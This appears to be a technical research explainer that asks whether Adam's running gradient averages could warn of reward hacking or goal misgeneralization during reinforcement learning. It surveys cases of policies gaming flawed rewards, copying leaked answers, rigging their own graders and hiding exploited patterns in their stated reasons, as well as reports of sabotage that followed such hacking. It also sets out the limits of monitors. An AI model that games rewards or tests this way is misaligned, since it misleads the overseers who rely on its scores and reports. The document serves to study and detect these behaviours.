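# Can an optimizer's internal state warn that a reinforcement-learning policy is changing its goal?

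## What an optimizer remembers and what a change of objective means

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The network, called the policy, chooses an action in each situation, and the score is called the reward. The optimizer is the software that adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that training can change. It uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the training objective with respect to each parameter, or how the objective would change if that parameter moved a little. Adam, the usual optimizer, also stores two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares.

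Those averages might also warn that a policy's goal is changing. Policies sometimes drift away from what their designers wanted and towards something else that happens to earn reward. Because the optimizer makes every update to the network, such a change could plausibly show up in the running averages, perhaps before anyone notices it in behaviour. Testing whether it does requires being clear about what Adam stores and what counts as a change of goal.

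### The training loop

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a short training loop for language models. The policy completes a prompt, a second network called a reward model scores the completion, and the optimizer takes a gradient step. The loop repeats with fresh completions, often for thousands or millions of batches. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, no reward model is necessary, and the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

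A verdict of "right" has no slope, so the optimizer can't differentiate the reward directly. Policy-gradient methods, which *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) lists as the most common choice for this stage of training, get around the problem by differentiating the policy's own probabilities:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

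Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the attempt did than average. The update makes the action more likely when $A$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The estimate uses only attempts the policy has made, so an exploit it never tries contributes nothing to the gradient, however much reward it would earn.

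*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which reuses each batch of attempts for several rounds of updates. Reuse is risky because the attempts came from a slightly older policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between an action's probability now and its probability when the policy sampled it, and clips this ratio to remove the incentive to push it outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) explains that a positive-advantage token contributes no gradient once its ratio reaches the top of the band, and a negative-advantage token contributes none once its ratio falls to the bottom. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the usual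 band and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty. The negative average came mostly from one task that went very badly. To estimate advantages, PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, the policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, their rewards are equal, and *ExTra* (2026) by convention sets every advantage to zero. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 answers per question. With a 0-or-1 reward, a lone success among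 64 gets an advantage of 7.9, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. Each successful use of a newly found trick, intended or not, is therefore reinforced most strongly while the trick is still rare.

### Adam's two running averages

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined the update. For one parameter $\theta$ with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, Adam first moves its average of gradients part of the way towards the new gradient:

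$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1})$$

It does the same for its average of squared gradients:

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

Dividing $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ gives a corrected average $\hat m_t$, and dividing $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$ gives $\hat v_t$. Adam then changes the parameter:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The first moment $m$ averages the gradient and the second moment $v$ averages its square. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how fast old gradients fade. At the default values of 0.9 and 0.999, a gradient's weight in $m$ halves in about seven steps and its weight in $v$ in about 700. Both averages start at zero, which would make them far too small at first, so the two divisions (bias correction) scale them up. The constant $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. The learning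 rate $\alpha$ is 0.001 by default, though reinforcement learning on language models uses much smaller values; the *DeepSeekMath* run used $10^{-6}$. The update has a minus sign because Adam minimizes a loss, which in reinforcement learning is the negative of the objective.

Suppose one parameter sees gradients of 0.2, 0.2 and then, abruptly, 2.0. With the default settings:

| Step | $g$ | $m$ | $v$ | $\hat m$ | $\sqrt{\hat v}$ | Change in parameter |
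|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.00004 | 0.200 | 0.200 | −0.00100 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.00008 | 0.200 | 0.200 | −0.00100 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.234 | 0.00408 | 0.864 | 1.167 | −0.00074 |

The gradient grew tenfold, but the step got smaller. With only three gradients recorded, the large one dominates $v$, so dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ more than cancels the increase.

Late in training the same jump has the opposite effect. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out what happens when a gradient holds steady for a very long time and then grows by a factor $k$ and stays there. After $n$ steps at the new size, the update, measured in multiples of the learning rate, is

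$$\frac{\beta_1^{n} + k\,(1-\beta_1^{n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{n} + k^2(1-\beta_2^{n})}}$$

For a tenfold jump, this gives 1.8 on the first step, rising to about 5.2 around the seventeenth, because $m$ adjusts to the new gradients much faster than $v$ does. Ellis and colleagues care about this because each new batch of attempts in reinforcement learning comes from a changed policy and gives the optimizer a slightly different task.

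The average $m$ reflects the consistent direction of a parameter's gradient, while $v$ reflects the gradient's size regardless of direction. If the gradient alternates between +0.2 and −0.2, $m$ hovers near zero while $v$ settles at 0.04. Their absolute scales mean little. Kingma and Ba point out that multiplying all gradients by a constant leaves the step unchanged, though it multiplies $v$ by the constant squared. Readings computed from $m$ and $v$, such as the effective learning rate for each parameter, can't show which attempts or rewards produced the gradients, because the averaging discards that information.

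The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that slope changes as the parameters change. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. For the loss $5x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$, the gradient is $(10x,\ y)$, the Hessian has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the sharpness is 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent reaches the minimum in the $x$ direction in one step. With a learning rate of 0.25, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.5, so it overshoots the minimum by more each time and the loss grows without bound. Sharpness therefore limits how large a step can be before training diverges.

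A steep, perfectly straight slope has a large squared gradient but no curvature, so a large $v$ does not necessarily indicate high curvature. The Hessian of a network with a billion parameters would have $10^{18}$ entries, too many to write down, so practitioners estimate sharpness indirectly.

### Wrong reward, or right reward and wrong lesson

Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward or the task, without doing the intended job. For example, if a call centre pays its staff a bonus for every ticket they close, a clerk may learn to collect the bonus by closing tickets unread, without solving the customers' problems.

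Suppose a dog gets a biscuit from its owner for bringing in the newspaper, which always lies on the porch. One morning the paper lands by the gate, but the dog runs straight to the porch and brings in a glove. The owner has only ever given biscuits for the newspaper. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though the training reward was correct.

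Both have well-known counterparts in machine learning. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball. Human judges scored the attempts from a camera image, and the policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only looked like it was grasping the ball. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes such scoring faults from cases where the scoring is reasonable but a bug or loophole in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

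The case most similar to the dog's is an agent trained on the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent ignore it much less often.

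The difference matters to anyone watching a training run, because reward hacking shows up during training, where a better judge could penalize it. The CoinRun agent did nothing wrong in training, because "reach the coin" and "run right" led to the same place. Goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to remain competent. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took the wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative reward. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count only the first case as goal misgeneralization, since in the second the agent had lost its competence and wasn't pursuing anything.

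### What "the policy's goal" means

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish two senses in which a network could have a goal. Its behavioral objective is whatever its behaviour appears to optimize. Its mesa-objective is a criterion represented inside the network, which the network uses to search among possible actions. Everything has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense, since even a bottle cap can be said to have the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but many networks may have no mesa-objective.

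Here, a policy's goal means the candidate goal that best predicts its behaviour in situations where two candidates imply different actions. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its behaviour equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent's route shows which description fits better. This test doesn't require the network to contain an explicit representation of a goal, and neither does the definition used by Shah and colleagues.

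A drawback of this definition is that behaviour usually fits more than one description. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to favour the explanation that it was simply moving right. They also found that the policy and its critic had learned different proxies, which makes it hard to infer a single goal from a training run that updates both.

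A proxy goal is something that earns reward in training but differs from the intended goal. An objective shift is a change during training in which goal best explains the policy's behaviour. Designers worry about shifts from the intended goal towards a proxy, but Shah and colleagues documented a shift from a proxy towards the intended goal. Their agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. Early in training it chopped even when only one to three trees remained, and it cut down every tree in most of its environments. After a long period of near-zero reward, it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees remained. The researchers tracked the change by testing the policy's behaviour at successive points in training, without looking inside the network.

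### Why read the optimizer at all

Behavioural tests of that sort depend on someone thinking of a situation in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. Reading the optimizer's state doesn't require that foresight. Most runs already have the necessary data, because language models are widely trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The run keeps $m$ and $v$ in memory anyway, so summarizing them requires no extra attempts or graders.

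The third attraction of a running average of gradients is that it doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct answer to earlier questions had always been "A". The models exploited the pattern, got later questions wrong, and gave plausible reasons that never mentioned it. The running average still depends on what the model does, since the policy's own attempts generate the gradients.

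Early warning would be useful. *RH-Detect* (2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to hack rewards in production training environments went on to misbehave more broadly, including by cooperating with malicious actors and attempting sabotage.

However, some training runs don't store both $m$ and $v$. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain stochastic gradient descent, which needs neither average, matches or beats AdamW in reinforcement learning for language models, and that momentum and per-parameter step sizes matter less there than in supervised fine-tuning. A monitor could compute $m$ and $v$ alongside such a run, but it would need extra memory. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) describes GRPO runs with Muon, an optimizer that averages gradients but keeps no $v$. Those runs use AdamW only for the embeddings,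 the output head and the normalization parameters, so a monitor built on $v$ would have no data for the weight matrices that make up most of the network.

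## Choosing the event to detect and dating its onset

Judging whether a monitor built on $m$ and $v$ raises an alarm early or late requires knowing when the policy's behaviour changed. This requires a way to label attempts, or saved copies of the policy (checkpoints), as serving the intended goal or a proxy. It also requires an onset rule, which uses the labels to choose the training step at which the change began. Neither the labels nor the rule should use the optimizer's state, because that would make the test circular.

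### Comparing the proxy reward with the true reward

The most direct way to label reward hacking is to score the same behaviour with both the training reward and a better measure that training never uses. If the policy is hacking, the training reward keeps rising while the better measure stalls or falls.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of this gap. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced the intended quantity with a different one, and one measured traffic speed only near a merge. They trained policies on the flawed rewards and evaluated those policies on the true ones. They mostly varied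 network size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but also training length, action precision and observation quality.

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, three in traffic and one in the epidemic, it fell abruptly at a certain network size. One traffic policy controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the flawed reward was average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, leaving those passengers stuck but keeping the far more numerous cars on the highway moving quickly.

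These jumps are between policies of different sizes, so they don't show when a change happens within a single run. Pan and colleagues varied training length only in Riverraid, where the two rewards moved together at first, but further training then lowered the true reward.

Because the jumps came with little warning, Pan and colleagues also set a detection task. A detector is given a trusted policy and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers assigned the correct labels from the true reward and left out ambiguous cases. The baseline detectors ran the unknown policy and measured how far its action probabilities differed from the trusted policy's in the same states, using either Jensen–Shannon or Hellinger distance. The percentages below are AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable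 one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, speed measured in one place | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed for commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
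| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Pan and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are right with the share of problems caught, at each detector's best threshold. These scores range from 0.58 to 0.92, which is less encouraging than it looks. In the first row, flagging all ten policies would score 0.82, exactly what all three detectors got. The detectors also judged finished policies, so their scores don't measure lead time.

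A gap between averages doesn't identify which attempts were hacks. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) therefore labelled every attempt in 325 training runs on programming problems as a hack, correct, or other. In most of these runs, the model could write the function that graded its code. They counted an attempt as a hack if it passed its own grading function but failed the real tests, or if it combined a correct solution with a rigged grading function, which they took to show an intent to hack. Comparing rewards would miss the second kind of hack, because a correct solution earns full marks whether or not the grading function is rigged.

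### Swapping a correct hint for a wrong one

Comparing rewards also fails when the loophole is a leaked answer, because a copied answer is still correct. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) put the answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem ID. To find out which responses depended on it, they replaced the ID with a wrong answer and asked again. They counted a response as a hack if the model answered correctly with the original ID but incorrectly with the replacement.

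Suppose the answer is 48 and we change the ID from 48 to 57. A model that works through the problem will still answer 48, while one that copies the ID will answer 57. Deleting the ID would be a weaker test, because a model that normally copies it may still solve the problem without it.

The test sometimes counts a model as hacking when it has not followed the hint. A model that switches from 48 to 61 has followed neither the hint nor the mathematics, but it counts as hacking because it fails with the wrong hint. Errors also arise by chance. A model that ignores IDs and solves a given problem on 60% of tries will be right the first time and wrong the second in 24% of pairs. Counting only answers that match the planted wrong number would remove most of these errors, and running the swap on a model trained without hints would show how many remain.

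Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, used the same test to follow a small model through training on these problems. By step 20, 92% of its responses were hacks. A model trained with the hints and no countermeasure scored 67.9% with the hint present, but its true accuracy by the swap test was 5.7%. The same model trained on clean prompts reached 48.4%.

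If the flaw is in the checker, there is no hint to swap. One checker in Wang, Joshi and colleagues' experiments accepted any negative number as correct, so they marked the responses again with a checker that didn't.

Some tasks allow neither test. On multiple-choice logic questions, a model can earn the reward by guessing, so Wang, Pham and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the written reasoning supported the answer. Such labels may be unreliable. The researchers could check a similar judge against the hint test on programming tasks. In one group, the judge rated every sampled response as honest, but the hint test put the honest share at 59%.

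### Situations that separate two goals

The hint swap is one way to put the policy in a situation where two candidate goals lead to different actions. Detecting goal misgeneralization requires such a situation, because the two rewards are equal during training.

The standard case is the CoinRun agent, which usually ran past a relocated coin. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO and Adam for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 generated levels, where the coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any. (They built a similar case from a maze where the cheese always sat in one corner.)

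The CoinRun agent's behaviour is hard to label because an agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by counting how many coins a policy would touch if it couldn't see them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline agent (55.50%). According to the paper, this difference plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck, with no attraction to the coin.

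A low score can also mean that the agent is bad at the new levels. Langosco and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that reached the end without the coin. They also proposed a formal test of whether a path is more probable under some goal from a list or under a fixed rule that maps what is in view to an action. On hand-built paths in a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that wandered at random after starting somewhere new. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

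*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a check that is easier to apply. It scores the policy on levels where the two goals conflict, using both the true reward and a proxy reward that is never used in training. If the true score is low and the proxy score is high, the policy has kept its skills and is using them for the wrong goal. If both are low, it probably lacks the skills to pursue either goal.

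Researchers also have to identify the right proxy goal. To distinguish the goal "move right" from "reach the wall", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, although the critic assigned its highest values to positions just before the wall.

To date a shift, someone would have to test checkpoints saved throughout training on these levels, and they might not find one. If an agent has run right ever since it learned to move, it has had the wrong goal all along and its objective never shifted. A comparison run with the intended goal is easy to produce, though. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

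### From labels to a date

In an invented run, the policy makes 200 attempts per step. A flawed checker gives a reward of 1 to every correct solution and every hack, so the hacked share of attempts is the training reward minus the true reward. There are no hacks before step 120, and the share rises steadily between the rows.

| Step | Training reward | True reward | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
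| 100 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0% |
| 120 | 0.425 | 0.420 | 0.5% |
| 160 | 0.480 | 0.450 | 3% |
| 180 | 0.540 | 0.440 | 10% |
| 200 | 0.660 | 0.380 | 28% |
| 220 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 50% |
| 240 | 0.900 | 0.220 | 68% |

The same alarm can be early or late depending on how onset is defined. Onset falls at step 120 if it means the first hack, at step 180 if it means hacks in 10% of attempts, and at step 220 if it means hacks in 50%. A monitor that raised its alarm at step 200 would be 80 steps late by the first-hack rule, 20 steps late by the 10% rule, and 20 steps early by the 50% rule.

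The first-hack rule is the most fragile of the three. If a policy hacks once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 256 has a 23% chance of containing a hack and a batch of 1,024 has a 64% chance, so the onset date depends on the batch size. Labelling errors can shift the date even more. If a labeller wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts, it will flag about two of the first 200, which puts the onset at the first step.

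A 10% threshold allows for a few mistakes and still leaves time to intervene, but it fails if the policy already hacks 12% of the time before training starts. In that case the threshold should be a rise above the starting rate. Deng and colleagues use a 50% threshold, which the policy reaches at different times in repeated runs of the same recipe. Hacking is hard to dispute at that level, but much of the damage has already happened.

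Another possible onset date, based on the definition of an objective shift, is the step at which the proxy starts to explain more of the policy's behaviour than the intended goal does. In the invented run, this happens shortly after step 200, when hacked attempts begin to outnumber solved ones.

Real runs show the same sensitivity. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on open-ended tasks that a second model scored, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen quirk, such as praising itself. Because they added the bonus themselves, they knew the gap between the training reward and the clean reward at every step. They dated onset to the first step where the average gap and the share of top-scoring answers with the quirk, each smoothed over five steps, both passed their thresholds.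 They applied 12 pairs of thresholds to each run and took the most common date.

In a run that rewarded a stock closing phrase in health advice, the 12 dates all fell between steps 91 and 95. In a run that rewarded a rigid three-part format, they ranged from step 301, the most common date, to step 443, because the model adopted the format gradually. A language-model agent that read the logs afterwards put the onset at step 383, 82 steps after the most common date and 60 steps before the date given by the strictest thresholds.

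All 12 dates came from the same labels, so disagreement about the labels doesn't explain their spread. People can also judge such quirks fairly consistently. Five of the researchers rated 120 answers from four runs on a three-point scale from absent to dominant, without knowing which stage of training each answer came from. All five agreed on 85 answers, and only one of the other 35 was rated absent by one researcher and dominant by another.

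Anyone testing optimizer readings should therefore choose the onset rule before looking at them, and report lead time under several thresholds. They also need a rule for runs that never reach the threshold. Deng and colleagues set the onset of these runs at the final step, which is convenient for predicting onset times but would mislead in a test of alarms. An alarm halfway through a run that never turned to hacking would be false, but it would appear to have come hundreds of steps before the onset. Such runs are common enough to matter, since two of the eight settings that Wang, Hao and colleagues tried produced no hacking.

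## What gradients can reveal about a policy's goal

After using behaviour to date the onset of a goal change, researchers can ask whether Adam's averages could respond to it at all. They can work out much of the answer with arithmetic before training a network. The averages contain only information from the gradients, which depend on a reward that may be the same for the intended goal and the proxy.

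### Nothing beyond the gradients

The optimizer computes $m$ and $v$ from the gradients, so no statistic of $m$ and $v$ can reveal a fact about the policy's goal that the gradients don't contain.

The averages, $m$ and $v$, hold information that the current weights lack. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) treats the weights, $m$ and $v$ together as the state of a training run, because the next step depends on all three as well as on the next batch. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) tested each average by swapping it between paired networks that had trained along different routes from a common ancestor, leaving the weights unchanged. Over 40 seeds, swapping $v$ reversed which of the two routes was more susceptible to ten further updates, while swapping $m$ made almost no difference. So $v$ holds information about training history that affects later learning.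 But that information is about gradient sizes, so it can help identify a goal only if different goals produce gradients of different sizes.

Averaging also loses information, starting within each batch. If two attempts give a parameter gradients of +3 and −1, their average is 1, the same as if both gave 1. The average of the squares would distinguish the two cases, at 5 and 1, but Adam doesn't compute it. *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers* (2025) notes that the original Adam and the version in common use average the gradients in a batch before squaring.

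*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) proves that $v - m^2$ has a precise interpretation as the variance of the gradients only when the two decay rates are equal. At the default settings they differ, so $m$ averages the gradients over the last few steps while $v$ averages their squares over hundreds.

### When hacks and correct answers earn the same reward

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved a stronger limit, which applies even to someone who logs everything. The proof concerns a verifier (an automatic checker) that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. The training record includes the prompts, answers, verdicts, parameters and gradients, and anything computed from them, including $m$ and $v$.

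The proof compares two versions of one training run. Every answer the verifier accepts is correct in the first version, but some are hacks in the second. Both versions start from the same weights and use the same random choices, so at the first step they draw the same prompt and answer, the verifier gives the same verdict, and the optimizer makes the same update. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two training records are identical. A monitor that raises an alarm in 90% of the runs with hacks must therefore also raise one in 90% of the matching runs without hacks.

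In their language-model experiment, a small model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. After training with GRPO and Adam, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the designers had wanted only the last two digits, the same run would have succeeded almost completely, and $m$ and $v$ would have had the same values at every step.

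The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the designers wanted. A monitor may still work on a particular task, as Moya and colleagues point out, because knowledge of the task can exclude one of the two possible truths. Hacks may also tend to produce a recognizable pattern of gradients, but researchers would have to learn that pattern from runs whose hacks had already been labelled, and it might not carry over to a new kind of hack.

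### Two weights, two goals

Goal misgeneralization is a different problem because the reward is correct, but we don't know what the policy will do in situations that didn't occur in training. A policy with only two weights can illustrate this.

Suppose a mouse at a junction must go left or right. The feature $x_{\text{corner}}$ is +1 if the corner of the maze is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and $x_{\text{cheese}}$ does the same for a piece of cheese. The mouse goes right with probability

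$$f(w_{\text{corner}}x_{\text{corner}} + w_{\text{cheese}}x_{\text{cheese}}), \qquad f(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

It earns a reward $r$ of 1 for choosing the side with the cheese and 0 otherwise. The two features disagree in a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Write $a$ for the action (+1 for right, −1 for left) and $\pi(a)$ for its probability. With the reward standing in for the advantage, one episode gives the gradient

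$$g = r\,a\,(1-\pi(a)) \times (x_{\text{corner}},\ x_{\text{cheese}})$$

If $\alpha = 0$, the features are always equal, so the two weights get the same gradient in every episode. Because $m$ and $v$ start at zero for both weights, the two weights always have the same $m$ and the same $v$, and Adam always moves them by the same amount.

The choice between the two goals then depends entirely on the initial weights. Suppose one run starts with a corner weight of 1 and a cheese weight of −1, and another starts with the values swapped. Each pair sums to zero, and only the sum affects behaviour while the features agree, so with the same random choices the runs have identical gradients throughout training. Once training has added 2 to every weight, both mice find the cheese 98% of the time. When the cheese is on the opposite side from the corner, which never happened in training, the first mouse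 goes to the corner 88% of the time and the second goes to the cheese 88% of the time. The two runs' optimizer states are exactly the same, although their weights differ.

If $\alpha$ is above zero, the disagreeing episodes push the two weights in opposite directions. The average gradients for increasing the reward are

$$\bar g_{\text{cheese}} = (1-\alpha)f'(s) + \alpha f'(d), \qquad \bar g_{\text{corner}} = (1-\alpha)f'(s) - \alpha f'(d)$$

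where $s$ is the sum of the weights, $d$ is the cheese weight minus the corner weight, and $f'$ is the slope of $f$. The slope is 0.25 at zero and shrinks as the policy becomes more certain of its choice. With both weights at zero and $\alpha = 0.1$, the average gradient is 0.25 for the cheese weight and 0.20 for the corner weight, and $m$ will reflect that difference.

The squared gradients of single episodes are still equal, because squaring turns both +1 and −1 into 1. Any difference in $v$ must come from averaging over a batch before squaring. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *Batch size invariant Adam*, give the relevant formula: the expected square of a batch gradient is the squared mean plus the variance divided by the batch size. For the same starting point and $\alpha = 0.1$:

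| Episodes per batch | Expected square, cheese weight | Expected square, corner weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.070 | 0.051 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.041 |

Larger batches reduce the noise that the two weights share, which exposes the difference between their means. Wang and Aitchison propose a version of Adam that squares gradients before averaging them. Applied to single episodes, it would give 0.125 in both columns at every batch size. These values are exactly equal only if both features have the same scale. If the cheese feature were ±2, its squared gradients would be four times as large even at $\alpha = 0$, for a reason unrelated to the goal.

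Later in training, $m$ can differ in sign between the two weights. Once both weights have reached 2, the agreeing episodes contribute little to the gradient, and the average gradients are 0.041 for cheese and −0.009 for the corner, so training has started to remove the proxy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies in a small gridworld changed from heading for the corner to heading for the cheese. Interpreting the sign of $m$ requires knowing which weight belongs to the corner. The parameters of a real network aren't labelled this way, and finding the relevant ones would probably take the same behavioural tests that the monitor was supposed to replace.

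A policy that is already committed to the corner is harder to recognize. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a policy with a corner weight of 4 and a cheese weight of 0 has exactly the same average gradients as one with those weights swapped, 0.018 for cheese and 0.014 for the corner, because $f'$ is the same for $d = 4$ and $d = -4$. The gradient noise differs, because the corner-seeking policy rarely goes to the cheese when the features disagree, and each time it does, the rewarded but improbable action produces a large gradient. Its mean squared gradient over single episodes is about six times the other policy's, but in batches of 64, the expected square for the cheese weight is only 9% higher. The average reward would distinguish the policies more clearly, at 0.89 for the corner-seeker and 0.98 for the cheese-seeker.

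The signal is weakest when $\alpha$, the share of levels that separate the two goals, is small, which is also when misgeneralization is most likely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that if training tolerates a shortfall of $\alpha$ or more from the best possible return, with returns scaled from 0 to 1, then a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can count as good enough. In its maze experiments with cheese usually in the corner, standard training kept producing corner-seekers until about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In a similar maze with a dish as the proxy, 1% was enough to prevent proxy-seeking. At $\alpha = 0.01$, more than half of all 64-episode batches contain no episode in which the goals disagree, so they give the two weights identical gradients.

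### What discovering a loophole does under GRPO

Reward hacking might still show up in the gradients, because a policy that finds a loophole suddenly starts earning reward where it earned little before. The size of this effect is easy to calculate under GRPO.

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt at a question earns the reward, by any means. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. In a group of $G$ independent attempts, the rewards differ with probability

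$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how hard a group pushes when its rewards do differ. If $k$ of the $G$ attempts succeed, the gradient from that question is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\right)$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the successful attempts more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the failures. The multiplier in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, it is 0.33 for a single success and 0.5 for an even split. Averaging it over all the groups that could occur, and counting unanimous groups as zero, gives the last column:

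| Success rate $p$ | Chance that eight rewards differ | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 0.03 |

If a loophole raises the success rate on some questions from 1% to 99%, the gradient signal from those questions should grow about eighteenfold and then fall back. The signal starts low because most groups contain no successes, even though training strongly reinforces each rare success.

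The same rise and fall happens when a policy learns the intended skill, because the formula contains the success rate but nothing about how the policy achieved it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, analyse groups that contain correct answers, hacks and failures, where a checker gives correct answers and hacks the same reward. In a group of 16, a lone accepted answer gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it is correct or a hack. Other harmless events, such as a change in the mix of questions, can also make gradients grow.

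Some hacks wouldn't produce the rise. If the policy already solves 40% of the affected questions without the hack, the multiplier starts at 0.45 and can grow only slightly before it falls.

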